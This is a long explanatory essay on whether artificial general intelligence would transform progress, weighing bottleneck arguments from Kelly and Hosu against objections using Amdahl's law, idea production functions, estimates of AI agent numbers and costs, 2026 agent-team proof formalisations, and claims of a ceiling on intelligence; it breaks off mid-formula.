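# Would artificial general intelligence change much? The case for limited practical impact and the strongest objections

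## The claim that AGI would change little

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do almost all the intellectual work a human can do. A superintelligence is an AI system far better than the best humans at almost all intellectual work. Wikipedia's *Artificial general intelligence* (2026) gives similar definitions. Bergmann and Downie (2024), in *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, an IBM guide, report that academics have reached no consensus on what would qualify as AGI. Some people think it already exists. Willison (2026) quotes the writer Robin Sloan, who announced in January 2026 that "AGI is here!" and that nobody will ever know exactly when it arrived.

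Most people who write about AGI assume it would transform the world, for good or ill. A minority makes the limited-impact argument, which holds that AGI would change the world little or slowly because progress is mainly held back by things other than a lack of intelligence, such as uncollected data, experiments that run for months, scarce metals, and factories that haven't been built. Each of these may be a bottleneck, meaning an input or step that sets the pace of a whole process, so that speeding up the other steps gains little.

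People who argue that AGI would change little tend to shift between that claim and the milder one that it would change things slowly. The bolder claim is that AGI would be useless, which a single important practical use would refute. The milder claim is that AGI would help, perhaps a great deal, but only as fast as laboratories, mines and ministries can work. Even a long list of successes would be consistent with the milder claim if they were spread over decades.

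### Kelly's "Thinkism"

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, made an early case for the slow version in *Thinkism*, a post on his blog The Technium dated 29 September 2008. He argues against the Singularity, the idea that self-improving machines would bring progress so fast that nobody today can picture what comes after. He quotes a scenario from its believers in which a smarter-than-human AI takes over the internet's idle computers within hours, solves protein folding in a few more, and emails rush orders to a dozen laboratories. Two days later, a courier delivers proteins that assemble themselves into a device for building more advanced nanotechnology.

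Kelly imagines the AI arriving on 12 February 2045, the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 97th birthday, and expects "not much" to happen the next day. He thinks believers in rapid change make the mistake of "a confusion between intelligence and work". They suppose that thinking hard enough about a problem will solve it, a belief he calls thinkism. He objects that nobody will find out how cells age by reading and contemplating everything in print, because the necessary facts are not in print. He also argues that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulation would not solve this problem, in his view, because somebody would still have to check the model against the real system, which runs at its own pace.

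Much of this argument concerns serial time, the calendar time taken by steps that must happen one after another. A laboratory can dose a thousand mice on the same morning, but it has to wait for the results before starting the follow-up trial, because the trial's design depends on them.

Kelly has "no doubt" that a superhuman AI would accelerate science, he hopes significantly, and he expects it to ask questions no human would ask. But he denies that the change would come quickly, so he belongs with the people who say "slowly", even though he tells his readers that they can relax.

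Part of the scenario Kelly mocked has since come true. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts protein structures, and *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) counts it among the breakthroughs of AI in biomedical research. No self-assembling nanodevice followed within a week. Kelly can fairly count this in his favour, but only slightly, because AlphaFold does a single job and could not have ordered such a device.

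### Hosu's essay

George Hosu makes the bolder claim most plainly in the title of his 2019 essay, *Artificial general intelligence is here, and it's useless*. Hosu, who worked in machine learning, wrote it for his own blog and then posted it on LessWrong, a forum where many readers regard AGI as a grave danger. He opened by calling their concern a myth that was "polluting the minds" of intellectuals, and the essay was poorly received. One reader replied nearly line by line and later apologised for being harsh.

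Under the provocation there is an argument, which comes out roughly as follows.

1. General intelligences already exist in large numbers. Hosu counts 7,714,576,923 of them, the human population at the time, most of them for hire at under two dollars an hour, and he notes that nobody complains of a shortage.
2. Nobody can define intelligence above the human level, or test for it cheaply. A machine that was supposed to have it would need to prove itself by results.
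3. There are three ways to train such a machine or put it to the test, and each meets a limit.
   - *Recorded data.* This works where somebody can find out the right answer afterwards, as with spotting cancer in scans. It fails for curing cancer, because a patient who dies under one treatment leaves no record of how the others would have gone.
   - *Simulation.* This would allow any number of trials, but it is ruinously expensive. Hosu's example of the state of the art in 2019 is a supercomputer worth tens of millions of dollars, simulating one medium-sized gene for a few nanoseconds.
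   - *Real resources.* The machine could try its ideas out in the world. But the resources are finite and belong to people, who will want proof before they hand any over, and developers might have to try out millions of candidate machines to find a good one.
4. Civilisation advances by using its tools to build better tools (bronze-age smiths lacked the furnaces for steel, not the brains), and each round takes materials and time.
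5. So intelligence is probably not the biggest bottleneck, and a superhuman machine, even if somebody managed to build one, might not be of much use.

The conclusion does not depend on all of this. The head-count argument applies only to machines of ordinary human ability, and even then it assumes, though Hosu does not say so, that the machine would resemble a hired human in every respect that matters. His line-by-line critic on LessWrong rejected that assumption, arguing that the machine might be no cleverer than a person and still be faster, cheaper or better at working in a team.

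The argument that AGI would change little doesn't need the claim that intelligence has no agreed definition, since a machine could cure a disease before anyone agreed on one. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) puts reasoning from such uncertainty in a category called "We Are Unsure About Something, Thus Don't Worry" and treats it as a plain error. At most, the lack of a definition means there is no test for intelligence, which gives the owners of laboratories and mines less reason to trust a machine with them.

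Hosu uses the limits on data, simulation and resources to make two arguments, without quite separating them. The first is that AGI would be hard to build. That may be so, but it doesn't show that AGI would be useless once built. The second is that a finished AGI would still have to establish each new fact by experiment, because no archive holds the results of untried treatments and no simulation can supply them. This is Kelly's argument again, with more detail about what simulation would require. Combined with the premise about tools, it makes a serious case that progress would stay slow, because new facts would remain hard to obtain and the equipment needed to obtain them would remain expensive.

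Hosu's title claims more than he was ready to defend. His argument doesn't show that AGI would be useless, and he half admits this. He writes that a superintelligence would "most certainly" help with building tools, though it would probably run into the same bottlenecks as people do. He also says he would be an idiot to doubt that machine learning will bring tremendous progress in the coming decades. His critic objected that ordinary machine learning needs data, money and laboratory time too, so if those shortages make AGI useless, they should also make machine learning useless, which Hosu plainly doesn't believe. In the discussion that followed, Hosu said instead that AI would bring some amount of progress, and that enthusiasts were expecting a hundred million times that amount. When he returned to the subject two years later, he argued mostly about speed, and guessed that more intelligent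 agents would speed up science somewhat without setting off a singularity.

Critics of the limited-impact argument have three main objections. The first is replication, the running of many copies of one AI system at once, which could add millions of researchers for less than any human workforce would cost. The second is that a better mind may need far fewer examples to learn the same thing, so a shortage of data might limit machines much less than humans. The third is that an AI that can do AI research might improve itself repeatedly until it could overcome limits that look fixed to us.

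### Amdahl's law

Kelly writes that thinking is only part of science, "maybe even a small part", but neither Kelly nor Hosu estimates how much of progress depends on it. AGI's effect on progress depends almost entirely on that share, as a formula from computer engineering shows.

Amdahl (1967), in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*, defended the single fast processor at a time when other designers hoped to gain speed by yoking many processors together. The difficulty with many processors is that some parts of a program have to run in sequence, and extra processors do nothing for those parts. The formula that now bears Amdahl's name carries over directly to research, or to any other project that is partly thinking and partly something else:

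speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the time that goes on thinking, and s is the factor by which thinking gets faster. If the whole project originally takes one unit of time, thinking takes p and everything else takes 1 − p. Faster thinking cuts the thinking time to p/s and leaves the rest unchanged, so the new duration is (1 − p) + p/s. The speed-up is the old duration, 1, divided by the new one. As s grows, p/s approaches zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − p), which it cannot exceed however fast thinking gets.

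If thinking takes 30% of a project's time, infinitely fast thinking makes the project 1/0.7 = 1.43 times as fast, and a ten-year programme still takes seven years. If thinking takes 90%, the project can go at most 10 times as fast, and the same programme takes one year. In Saylor Academy's textbook example from computing, 95% of a program can run in parallel, so the program can run at most 20 times as fast.

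| Share of time spent thinking (p) | Thinking 2× faster | 10× faster | 100× faster | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.18 | 1.37 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| 0.50 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 1.82 | 5.26 | 9.17 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 1.98 | 9.17 | 50.3 | 100 |

In the 30% row, thinking ten times faster already gives almost the whole gain, so a superintelligence would be barely more useful than an AGI of that speed. In the 99% row, the gains continue well beyond a tenfold speedup, and a superintelligence would be vastly more useful. The arithmetic is the same whether s comes from one fast mind or from many copies dividing the work, as long as the thinking can be divided.

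The formula also shows that "useless" is a strong claim. Even if p is only 30%, finishing in seven years what used to take ten is worth a lot of money. AGI would be useless only if p were close to zero or s stayed close to 1. Hosu's head count of human minds is meant to suggest, more or less, the second condition. The slow version of the claim requires only a moderate p.

Hosu's critic on LessWrong drew an analogy with travel. A vehicle's speed is only a proxy for how long a journey takes, because there are also stops, loading and unloading. Yet it would have been foolish to predict, before aeroplanes, that faster vehicles would not shorten the Atlantic crossing. That is right, but the example favours the critic, because passengers on a liner spent nearly the whole journey moving, so p was close to 1. A better engine would hardly shorten a trip on a harbour ferry that takes longer to board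 than to cross. The strength of the analogy therefore depends on whether research is more like the liner or the ferry.

Hebenstreit and colleagues estimate the effect on biomedicine using a hypothetical but typical project with 24 months of cognitive work and 12 months of laboratory work. Doing the cognitive work 100 times faster, with the laboratory work unchanged, would cut the project from 36 months to 12.2, making it about three times as fast. If robots also did the laboratory work 25 times faster, except for three months of biological waiting that nothing can shorten, the project would take 3.6 months, and waiting would make up five-sixths of that time.

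Hebenstreit and colleagues also asked eight senior researchers about real projects. These had lasted 72 months on average, with cognitive tasks taking 73% of the time, so even if those tasks took no time at all, projects would be only 3.7 times faster. This estimate rests on a very small sample, and it is probably too high because the paper classes everything except running experiments as cognitive. That includes ethics approval and the publication process, where much of the time is spent waiting for other people. The paper cites one study in which peer review took 17 weeks, although a reviewer spends only about six hours on each round. Faster thinking would save some of those six hours, but saving weeks would require changing how journals work or replacing the reviewers.

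The formula can also be used to work out what a forecast assumes. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has predicted that AI could compress a century of biological progress into five to ten years, a speed-up of 10 to 20 times. If AI sped up only the thinking, thinking would have to account for at least 90 to 95% of the time biology now takes. If it accounts for less, AI would have to shorten the other steps as well.

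Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, finds Amodei's forecast compatible with an Amdahl-type limit but places the slow part in human judgement instead. People have to tell an AI system what they want and then check what it did, and in Liang's model this effort grows in proportion to the size of the task. A better system lowers the effort per decision, but total effort still grows proportionally. This is plausible for today's coding assistants but less plausible as a limit on AGI, which by definition could do most of the judging itself. Liang's model also excludes AI that pursues its own goals.

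Liang also mentions a counterpoint, Gustafson's law of 1988. Amdahl's formula gives the time needed to finish a fixed task, but John Gustafson, a computer scientist, observed that people who get more processors usually take on bigger tasks. If thinking cost almost nothing, a research institute might likewise start many more projects, each taking almost as long as before. It would then produce far more per year without any single cure coming much sooner, provided there were enough laboratories.

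The critics mainly attack a different assumption, that the other steps take just as long however good the thinking gets. Amdahl's formula builds this in by holding 1 − p fixed. That is reasonable for processors, because a faster chip runs the same program, but a better scientist changes the experiments. *Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, lists four ways a superintelligence could get through experiments sooner: running them faster, running them more efficiently, running more of them in parallel, and choosing more useful ones to begin with. It adds that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one needs a thousand to discover.

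If better thinking also shortens all the other steps by a factor of r, the speed-up becomes 1 / ((1 − p)/r + p/s). With p at 0.3 and r at 1, the ceiling is still 1.43. If needing a hundredth of the experiments meant needing a hundredth of the time, r would be 100 and the ceiling 143. So two people can agree on how much of science is thinking and still differ a hundredfold on how much AGI could speed it up.

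The figures of ten and a thousand are only illustrative, and nobody has measured r because the machine does not exist yet. Needing fewer experiments also does not necessarily save time. Suppose a laboratory runs its thousand experiments in ten rounds, with a hundred in parallel each round, and uses the results of each round to design the next. A machine that needed only one experiment per round would save 99% of the materials but no time. To save time, it would have to reduce the number of rounds or shorten each one.

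## More minds: whether cheap copies would help

Hosu starts with the billions of people who can be hired for under two dollars an hour, and whose upkeep he puts at five to fifty dollars a day. If a shortage of minds were holding back progress, he reasons, people would have noticed. But few people would name a much higher birth rate as the best way to improve the future. Employers aren't bidding up wages for ordinary mental work, and hundreds of millions of people with good brains can't find jobs. Hosu concludes that 70 billion people would not do much better than 7 billion, and he asks why artificial brains should be different.

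When readers attacked this, he said he had never meant it to stand alone. Human minds are the only general intelligences anyone can observe. Adding more of them seems to do little, so he was inclined to think that adding artificial ones would do little too.

Hosu argues that adding brains "doesn't scale linearly", so ten times the brains would give less than ten times the result. This doesn't show that the gain would be small, because less than ten times could mean nine times or 1.1 times. His critic on LessWrong agreed that the returns were less than proportional but thought they were still significant, and that the advantages artificial minds might have in speed, cost and teamwork would be enough to make them enormously powerful.

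The birth rate is also a poor test. A child needs more than twenty years of food, housing and schooling before doing any research, and most never do any. People who don't want a baby boom may still want another thousand trained engineers immediately, and companies and governments constantly compete for such people.

In 2026 the economist Noah Smith argued that artificial minds differ from human ones because they are capital, meaning things like machines and buildings that people make in order to produce other things. The number of human minds depends on fertility, which is falling and which nobody knows how to raise by much. Artificial minds run on chips in data centres, so a society can build more of them by investing more of its output. Smith compares this to discovering a way to manufacture land in any city. He grants that the copies would not be free and that physical jobs would also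 need robots. His argument doesn't depend on the machines being cleverer than people, and the essay in which he made it took seriously the idea that intelligence beyond the human level may be worth little.

The stock of this kind of capital is growing very fast. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate it grows tenfold in just under two years, while the last tenfold increase in the human population took roughly two and a half centuries. Better software and better-suited chips make the capacity to run AI agents grow even faster. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that it grew 4.6-fold in a year when raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

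### What ten times the researchers would do

Economists who study growth have a standard way of writing down how much extra minds help. They call it the idea production function:

new ideas per year = θ × S^λ × A^φ

S is the number of researchers, A is the existing stock of ideas, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much the rate of discovery rises as the number of researchers grows. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers find ideas twice as fast. Economists usually expect λ to be below 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work and compete for the same discoveries. The exponent φ (phi) measures whether past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find.

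If λ is 0.75, ten times as many researchers produce 10^0.75 = 5.6 times as many ideas per year, and a thousand times as many produce 178 times as many ideas. The result depends heavily on λ, especially when there are many copies.

| λ | 10× the researchers | 100× | 1,000× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 5.6 |
| 0.50 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.75 | 5.6 | 32 | 178 |
| 1.00 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

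Hosu's claim that 70 billion people would be little better than 7 billion amounts to a guess that λ is well under 0.25.

The function also shows why his observation about wages proves less than it seems to. A wage reflects at most what one more worker adds, not what all workers add together. At λ = 0.75, a tenfold increase in researchers cuts the contribution of one extra researcher by 44%, while total output rises 5.6-fold. So minds can be cheap to hire and still very useful collectively. Researchers' wages also leave out much of what they contribute, because people all over the world can use a good idea without paying the person who had it. And low pay often depends more on where people work than on their minds, since the same worker can earn several times as much after moving to a richer country.

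Nobody knows the value of λ with much precision. If the number of researchers grows at a steady rate n, the stock of ideas eventually grows at the rate λn/(1 − φ), provided φ is below 1. Long-run growth data therefore determine only the ratio of λ to 1 − φ. A λ of 0.75 with 1 − φ equal to 3 gives the same growth as a λ of 0.25 with 1 − φ equal to 1, but the first pair makes a sudden thousandfold increase in researchers about thirty times as valuable as the second does. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb assumed λ rather than measuring it in their 2020 paper *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, using 1 for the main results and 0.75 as a check.

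The best-known evidence that more people produce more ideas comes from a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer. He argued that if each person has the same small chance of inventing something, and everybody can use the invention, larger populations should advance faster. For most of history better technology also fed more people, so population growth should have sped up as the population rose. Kremer found that it did from prehistory until about the 1960s. He also compared lands that rising seas cut off from each other at the end of the last ice age. By 1500 the Old World, with the most people, had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania.

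This counts somewhat against Hosu's argument, but it is not strong evidence about AI copies. The separated landmasses were few, and they differed in crops, animals and climate as well as population. Kremer's mechanism also works over thousands of years, during which people built up tools and institutions as their numbers grew.

Sceptics prefer the evidence from Bloom and his colleagues, who found that keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. In the American economy as a whole, research effort had to double about every 13 years to keep growth steady. Hosu could say that the extra researchers did not make growth any faster. But growth would have slowed without them, so the finding is also a reason to want many more minds, particularly if the human population is about to shrink.

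At least in the model, a larger workforce keeps its advantage even as ideas get harder to find. Two workforces that start from the same knowledge and aim at the same discoveries face the same difficulty at each step, whatever φ is. A workforce S times as large completes each step S^λ times as fast. If λ is 0.75, ten times as many scientists could do in 18 years what today's scientists, at constant numbers, would do in a century. A thousand times as many would need less than seven months.

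The seven-month figure is not believable because the function has no separate term for laboratories, materials, or steps that cannot run in parallel. Economists infer λ from periods when equipment grew along with the number of researchers. If only the number of minds grew, the same λ would greatly overstate how much they would speed up research. It is more reliable for fields where researchers need little except time to think.

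### Copying one good worker

Hosu anticipated part of the reply, conceding that a few million more average minds might not help but a few dozen people like John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped found game theory and computer science, might make a huge difference. He answered that nobody can reliably define or test for that kind of quality, and that even geniuses are replaceable. He guessed that without the physicist Max Planck, quantum mechanics would have arrived only a few years later.

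That guess supports his critics' case, because if losing a scientist like Planck delays one field by a few years, adding one to every field might advance each by a few years, and the fields build on one another.

Copying can add researchers without lowering their average quality, an advantage over hiring that the count of seven billion minds leaves out. A university that wants ten more excellent chemists has to find them, and the tenth will probably be less good than the first. A company with one excellent artificial chemist can run ten, all equally good, and pay for the training once. Suppose the best researcher in a group does the work of five average ones, and quality counts in the function the same way as numbers. Ten copies of that researcher for every member of the group would then count as a fiftyfold increase in S. At λ = 0.75, that gives 19 times the output, compared with 5.6 times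 from ten average researchers for every member.

Copies have a weakness of their own, though. A hundred people who trained in different places will try different things, while a hundred copies of one system may all try the same thing and miss the same mistake. The effect is easy to calculate for a simple case, in which the copies all estimate some quantity and someone takes the average. If each estimate has an error variance of σ², and the errors of any two copies have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average over n copies is

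σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If errors are independent (ρ = 0), averaging ten estimates cuts the variance to a tenth of a single estimate's. If ρ = 0.5, averaging ten cuts it only to 55%, and averaging a million still leaves about half. Giving copies different instructions, evidence or roles should lower ρ, but developers can't assume that the copies' errors will be independent.

Copies can share notes instantly, which ought to reduce duplication, but they may still work together poorly. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents that cooperate efficiently when one can treat another as a tool, sending it a clear request and getting back a clear result. The agents struggle when they are long-lived peers with separate goals and no clear hierarchy, and a research field looks much more like that arrangement.

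### How many copies, and at what price

In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimated how many agents the current wave of chip-building could support. They work for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends. They define an agent as one continuously running session of a model such as those behind today's coding assistants. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which is scarce, so Li and Bye used projected memory shipments for 2025 to 2027 to estimate how many chips manufacturers could produce. They then multiplied the number of chips by the number of agents one chip can run at once.

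The hardware could run an estimated tens to hundreds of millions of agents using the most capable models. Because agents work through nights and weekends, they would supply as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. On a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents, which would work as many hours as 8 billion people. Some of these chips do not exist yet, and slow construction of data centres could delay their use.

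UNESCO counted about nine million full-time researchers worldwide in 2018. If every top-model agent did research, and did it as well as those people, S would rise roughly 17- to 79-fold. With λ at 0.75, output would rise 8- to 26-fold, again assuming that everything else researchers need grew too. These figures are closer to an upper limit for the next few years than a forecast, because agents are not yet that good at research in general and their owners will use most of them for other work.

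The price is harder to establish. Li and Bye calculate that if a fifth of the computing power served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. Scaling that up to all the hardware and dividing by the hours of work gives very roughly $9 to $90 an hour. By that estimate, the best agents still cost more than the $2-an-hour workers Hosu describes, though an agent may do much more in an hour. Hosu noted in 2019 that Amazon was using human labour behind its Alexa assistant because it cost less than machine learning. Humans are unlikely to stay cheaper for long, because the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology did, as Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief*.

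At 2026 prices, buyers wanted more artificial thinking than the chips could provide, so Hosu's remark that nobody complains of a shortage of minds has not held for machines. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Sevilla found that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, was growing much faster than supply. Customers could still be wrong about what they are buying, and Li and Bye think the building boom could yet end in a glut.

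### Teams of agents at work

Two large mathematical projects in 2026 showed what many copies can do together. Both formalised proofs, which means rewriting them in a language so exact that a computer can check every step. Lean is the most prominent such language. Mathematicians skip steps that their readers can fill in, but a Lean proof must include every step, so formalising a long proof takes an enormous amount of work.

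The first project dealt with Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995, in 129 pages. A community effort to formalise the proof began in 2024 under Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, and mathematicians expected it to take years. In September 2026 Anthropic published a complete formal proof, which dozens of copies of its Claude model had written in 11 days. The proof was 13 million lines long and used 29,500 intermediate theorems. Human input was limited to occasional high-level instructions from a researcher, such as a request to finish a particular theorem soon.

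More copies did not help until somebody organised them. In the early attempts, the agents soon lost track of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. The effort succeeded after it moved to Prove2Me, a platform by Tianyi Peng and collaborators at Columbia University. According to DAPLab (2026), the laboratory behind the platform, Prove2Me keeps all the mathematical statements in one structure and tracks which depend on which. An agent could split a hard statement into easier ones, and other agents could look up which pieces were ready for work. Each proof sat in its own file, so the agents did not have to edit the same text.

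Two months later, a larger team of 1,000 agents, one lead and 999 helpers, reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without using Prove2Me and without a researcher steering them (Martin, 2026, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*). The agents divided the work by claiming tasks and leaving notes in an ordinary shared database. Each agent had its own virtual machine because, when agents shared a single machine, more than half of the runs with 100 agents had to stop or restart after running out of memory, disk space or processing power.

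The second run was about nine times as fast as the first, but the extra copies explain only part of the speedup. The agents ran on a newer model, and the researchers gave them a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas (small supporting theorems) already proved in the first run. The agents wrote a third as many tokens as before, and their proof was one-seventh as long. So a factor of three came from needing less text, and the other factor of three from writing it faster. The number of agents rose from "dozens" to a thousand, perhaps ten- to fortyfold, but together they produced text only about three times as fast. Some may have been waiting for Lean, for the database or for each other. The runs differ too much to estimate λ, but they provide no evidence that output rises in proportion to the number of agents.

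The agents' thinking was at least cheap. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $40 per million output tokens, so the 6 billion tokens of the first run would cost about $240,000 and the 2 billion of the second about $80,000. If all thousand agents in the second run worked for the full 28.7 hours, that is less than three dollars per agent per hour, close to what Hosu would pay a human. The true cost is higher, because customers also pay for the text a model reads. Customers can also pay twice as much per token for up to 2.5 times the speed, an option human workers can't offer.

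The second, larger project formalized the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians proved the classification in more than 500 articles running to some 15,000 pages. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of Lean. 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, says the system broke the proof into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks. People still did a good deal of the work, and *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 human contributors.

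Mathematicians had earlier formalised one important part of the classification, the Feit–Thompson theorem, by hand. It took 15 people six years, according to *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report about a rival project led from Tsinghua University. The Tsinghua team's agents formalised that theorem and three others in about seven months. The team found that the work went 4.2 times as fast when independent tasks ran at the same time as when they ran one after another. To avoid conflicts, the team made changes one at a time when they could affect the whole proof.

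### Why proofs are the easiest case

Copies help more with formalisation than with almost any other intellectual work, mainly because Lean can check an answer with very little computation. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of proving some lemma. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% after a hundred attempts and 99% after five hundred. The team keeps the proof that passes. Without a way to tell which attempt was right, the extra attempts would get in the way. Agents that share a blind spot will gain less from repetition, but Lean still stops their errors from reaching the rest of the team.

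A checker also makes the pieces of a proof easy to combine. Once a team has fixed the exact statement of a lemma, one agent can prove it while another builds on it, and neither has to read or trust the other's work. In most research, a scientist needs to know the last result before choosing what to do next. Proofs also need no laboratory, and in both of these projects human mathematicians had already worked out how to prove the results. Anthropic itself contrasts its Fermat proof, where the new part was the checking, with recent AI work on the Riemann hypothesis, which produced new mathematics.

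Even here, a few jobs needed more than Lean. Lean can check that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement means what its authors intended, so Anthropic also compared its version of Fermat's theorem with the one in the standard Lean library. Axiom's project found 34 noteworthy problems in the published record. The most serious was in the argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, and fixing it involved a new theorem and consultation with experts on the original proof.

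Most office work has no automatic checker like Lean. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave AI models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects, and graded them by the standards they apply to people. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In a colleague's earlier trial, AI had failed every task, so this is rapid improvement. But a manager who had a thousand copies plan a research project would get plans with different faults, or all with the same fault, and would need a person or a more reliable model to find a good one.

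## Better minds: whether intelligence meets a ceiling

Copying only multiplies the ability a system already has. A better mind might also choose experiments that no number of ordinary researchers would think of, and so raise the factor r in the extended version of Amdahl's formula. Several writers doubt that any mind could be much better than the best human ones. If they are right, superintelligence is impossible, and AGI would provide more thinking of roughly human quality.

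### High scores and high achievement

In *Artificial general intelligence is here and it's useless*, Hosu writes that people roughly agree on who is bright but disagree "to no end" about who is brightest. IQ tests don't settle the matter, and Hosu lists five people famous for enormous scores whose achievements he calls "rather unimpressive". The list is a poor one, since it includes Terence Tao, who won the Fields Medal. But it is reasonable to say that a record score guarantees very little, even though highly accomplished people nearly always have high IQs. Hosu expects the same of any test for machines. If developers selected machines by their scores, they might get the equivalent of a person with an IQ of 300 who can't tie their shoelaces.

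His critic on LessWrong recognised this as Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people target it, and considered it a decent and novel argument. The critic replied that developers look for systems that get things done in the world, then copy and modify those, rather than trying to maximise a test score.

The pattern Hosu noticed would appear even if extra intelligence always helped. Suppose IQ and achievement both follow bell curves, with a correlation of 0.5. A person's expected achievement would then be half as many standard deviations above average as their IQ. The top scorer among 7.7 billion people would be about 6.3 standard deviations above average in IQ but only about 3.15 in expected achievement, a level that some six million people would reach or exceed. So the top scorer would probably be successful but obscure, even though each additional IQ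 point would raise expected achievement by the same amount at every level.

Hosu also thinks it "highly unlikely" that a definition of intelligence exists. His critic referred him to the work of Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. In 2007 Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed a definition that applies to machines of any ability:

intelligence of an agent = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment, so each extra bit of complexity halves the environment's weight. An agent scores high by doing well in many environments, especially simple ones.

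AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter described in 2000, gets the highest possible score. At each step it considers every program that could have produced its observations so far, gives the shorter ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build it, because the calculation would require knowing which programs ever finish running, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine this. The scores also depend on the programming language used to measure program length, and no language is obviously the right one.

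AIXI therefore refutes the claim that nobody can define intelligence above the human level, but it doesn't give developers a usable test. The score has a maximum, which gives some support to the idea of a ceiling, but nothing in the formula implies that humans are near it.

### Chollet's ball

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as a kind of efficiency, with the aim of comparing systems with each other and with people. The blog post *Chollet general intelligence test* explains his ratio, which compares the difficulty of the new problems a system can solve with the knowledge it started from, including its built-in assumptions and its training. If two systems solve a problem equally well, the one that started with less knowledge counts as more intelligent.

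In a series of posts in March 2026, quoted on Noah Smith's blog Noahpinion, Chollet argued that this ratio has an upper limit. He calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", and complains that people imagine it as being like height and talk about a future AI with an IQ of 10,000. He compares raising the ratio to making a ball rounder, rather than building a taller tower. Beyond some point the ball is so nearly round that more work hardly makes a difference. Chollet grants that smart people are not quite at the bound. He also expects machines to have faster processing, more working memory and perfect recall, but he thinks people can get most of these advantages from external tools.

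Smith had suggested something similar a year earlier. He wrote that talking to Tao about mathematics is like talking to a superhuman, but that Tao would sound like a fairly smart normal person if asked where to get lunch. This may be because nobody could give much better advice about lunch.

We can know that a limit exists without knowing how far away it is. Physics limits the share of heat that an engine can turn into work. Early eighteenth-century steam engines converted about 1%, and the best gas-fired power stations now convert more than 60%. Chollet thinks clever people are close to the limit on intelligence, but nobody has measured how close.

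Small improvements near the ceiling could still be valuable in work with many steps. Suppose a project has 500 steps, and a mistake in any one of them ruins it. A worker who gets each step right 99% of the time will complete the project 0.7% of the time. At 99.9% per step, the worker will complete it 61% of the time. Checking the work along the way would narrow the difference.

Chollet's ratio also measures how efficiently a system learns, which is different from how much it can do. A machine could learn no more efficiently than a person and still become far more capable by learning from far more material, and the ratio would not reflect that gain. So the bound could be real and still put no obvious limit on what machines can do. In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Towell agrees that intelligence is not like height but considers Chollet's post "mostly wrong".

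### Irreducible error

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a testable version of the argument. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) focuses on power, the ability to change one's surroundings, rather than intelligence. Modern humans have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but are far more powerful because they have better tools and more knowledge. Machines beat people at chess because chess rewards fast calculation, but Narayanan and Kapoor think few real-world tasks are like that. In many other tasks they expect a high irreducible error, the part of a prediction's error that no forecaster could remove with the information available, and they think people are already close to that limit.

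The idea is easy to express with the Brier score, a common way to grade forecasts. It is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the available information makes the chance of an event p, and the forecaster says q, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

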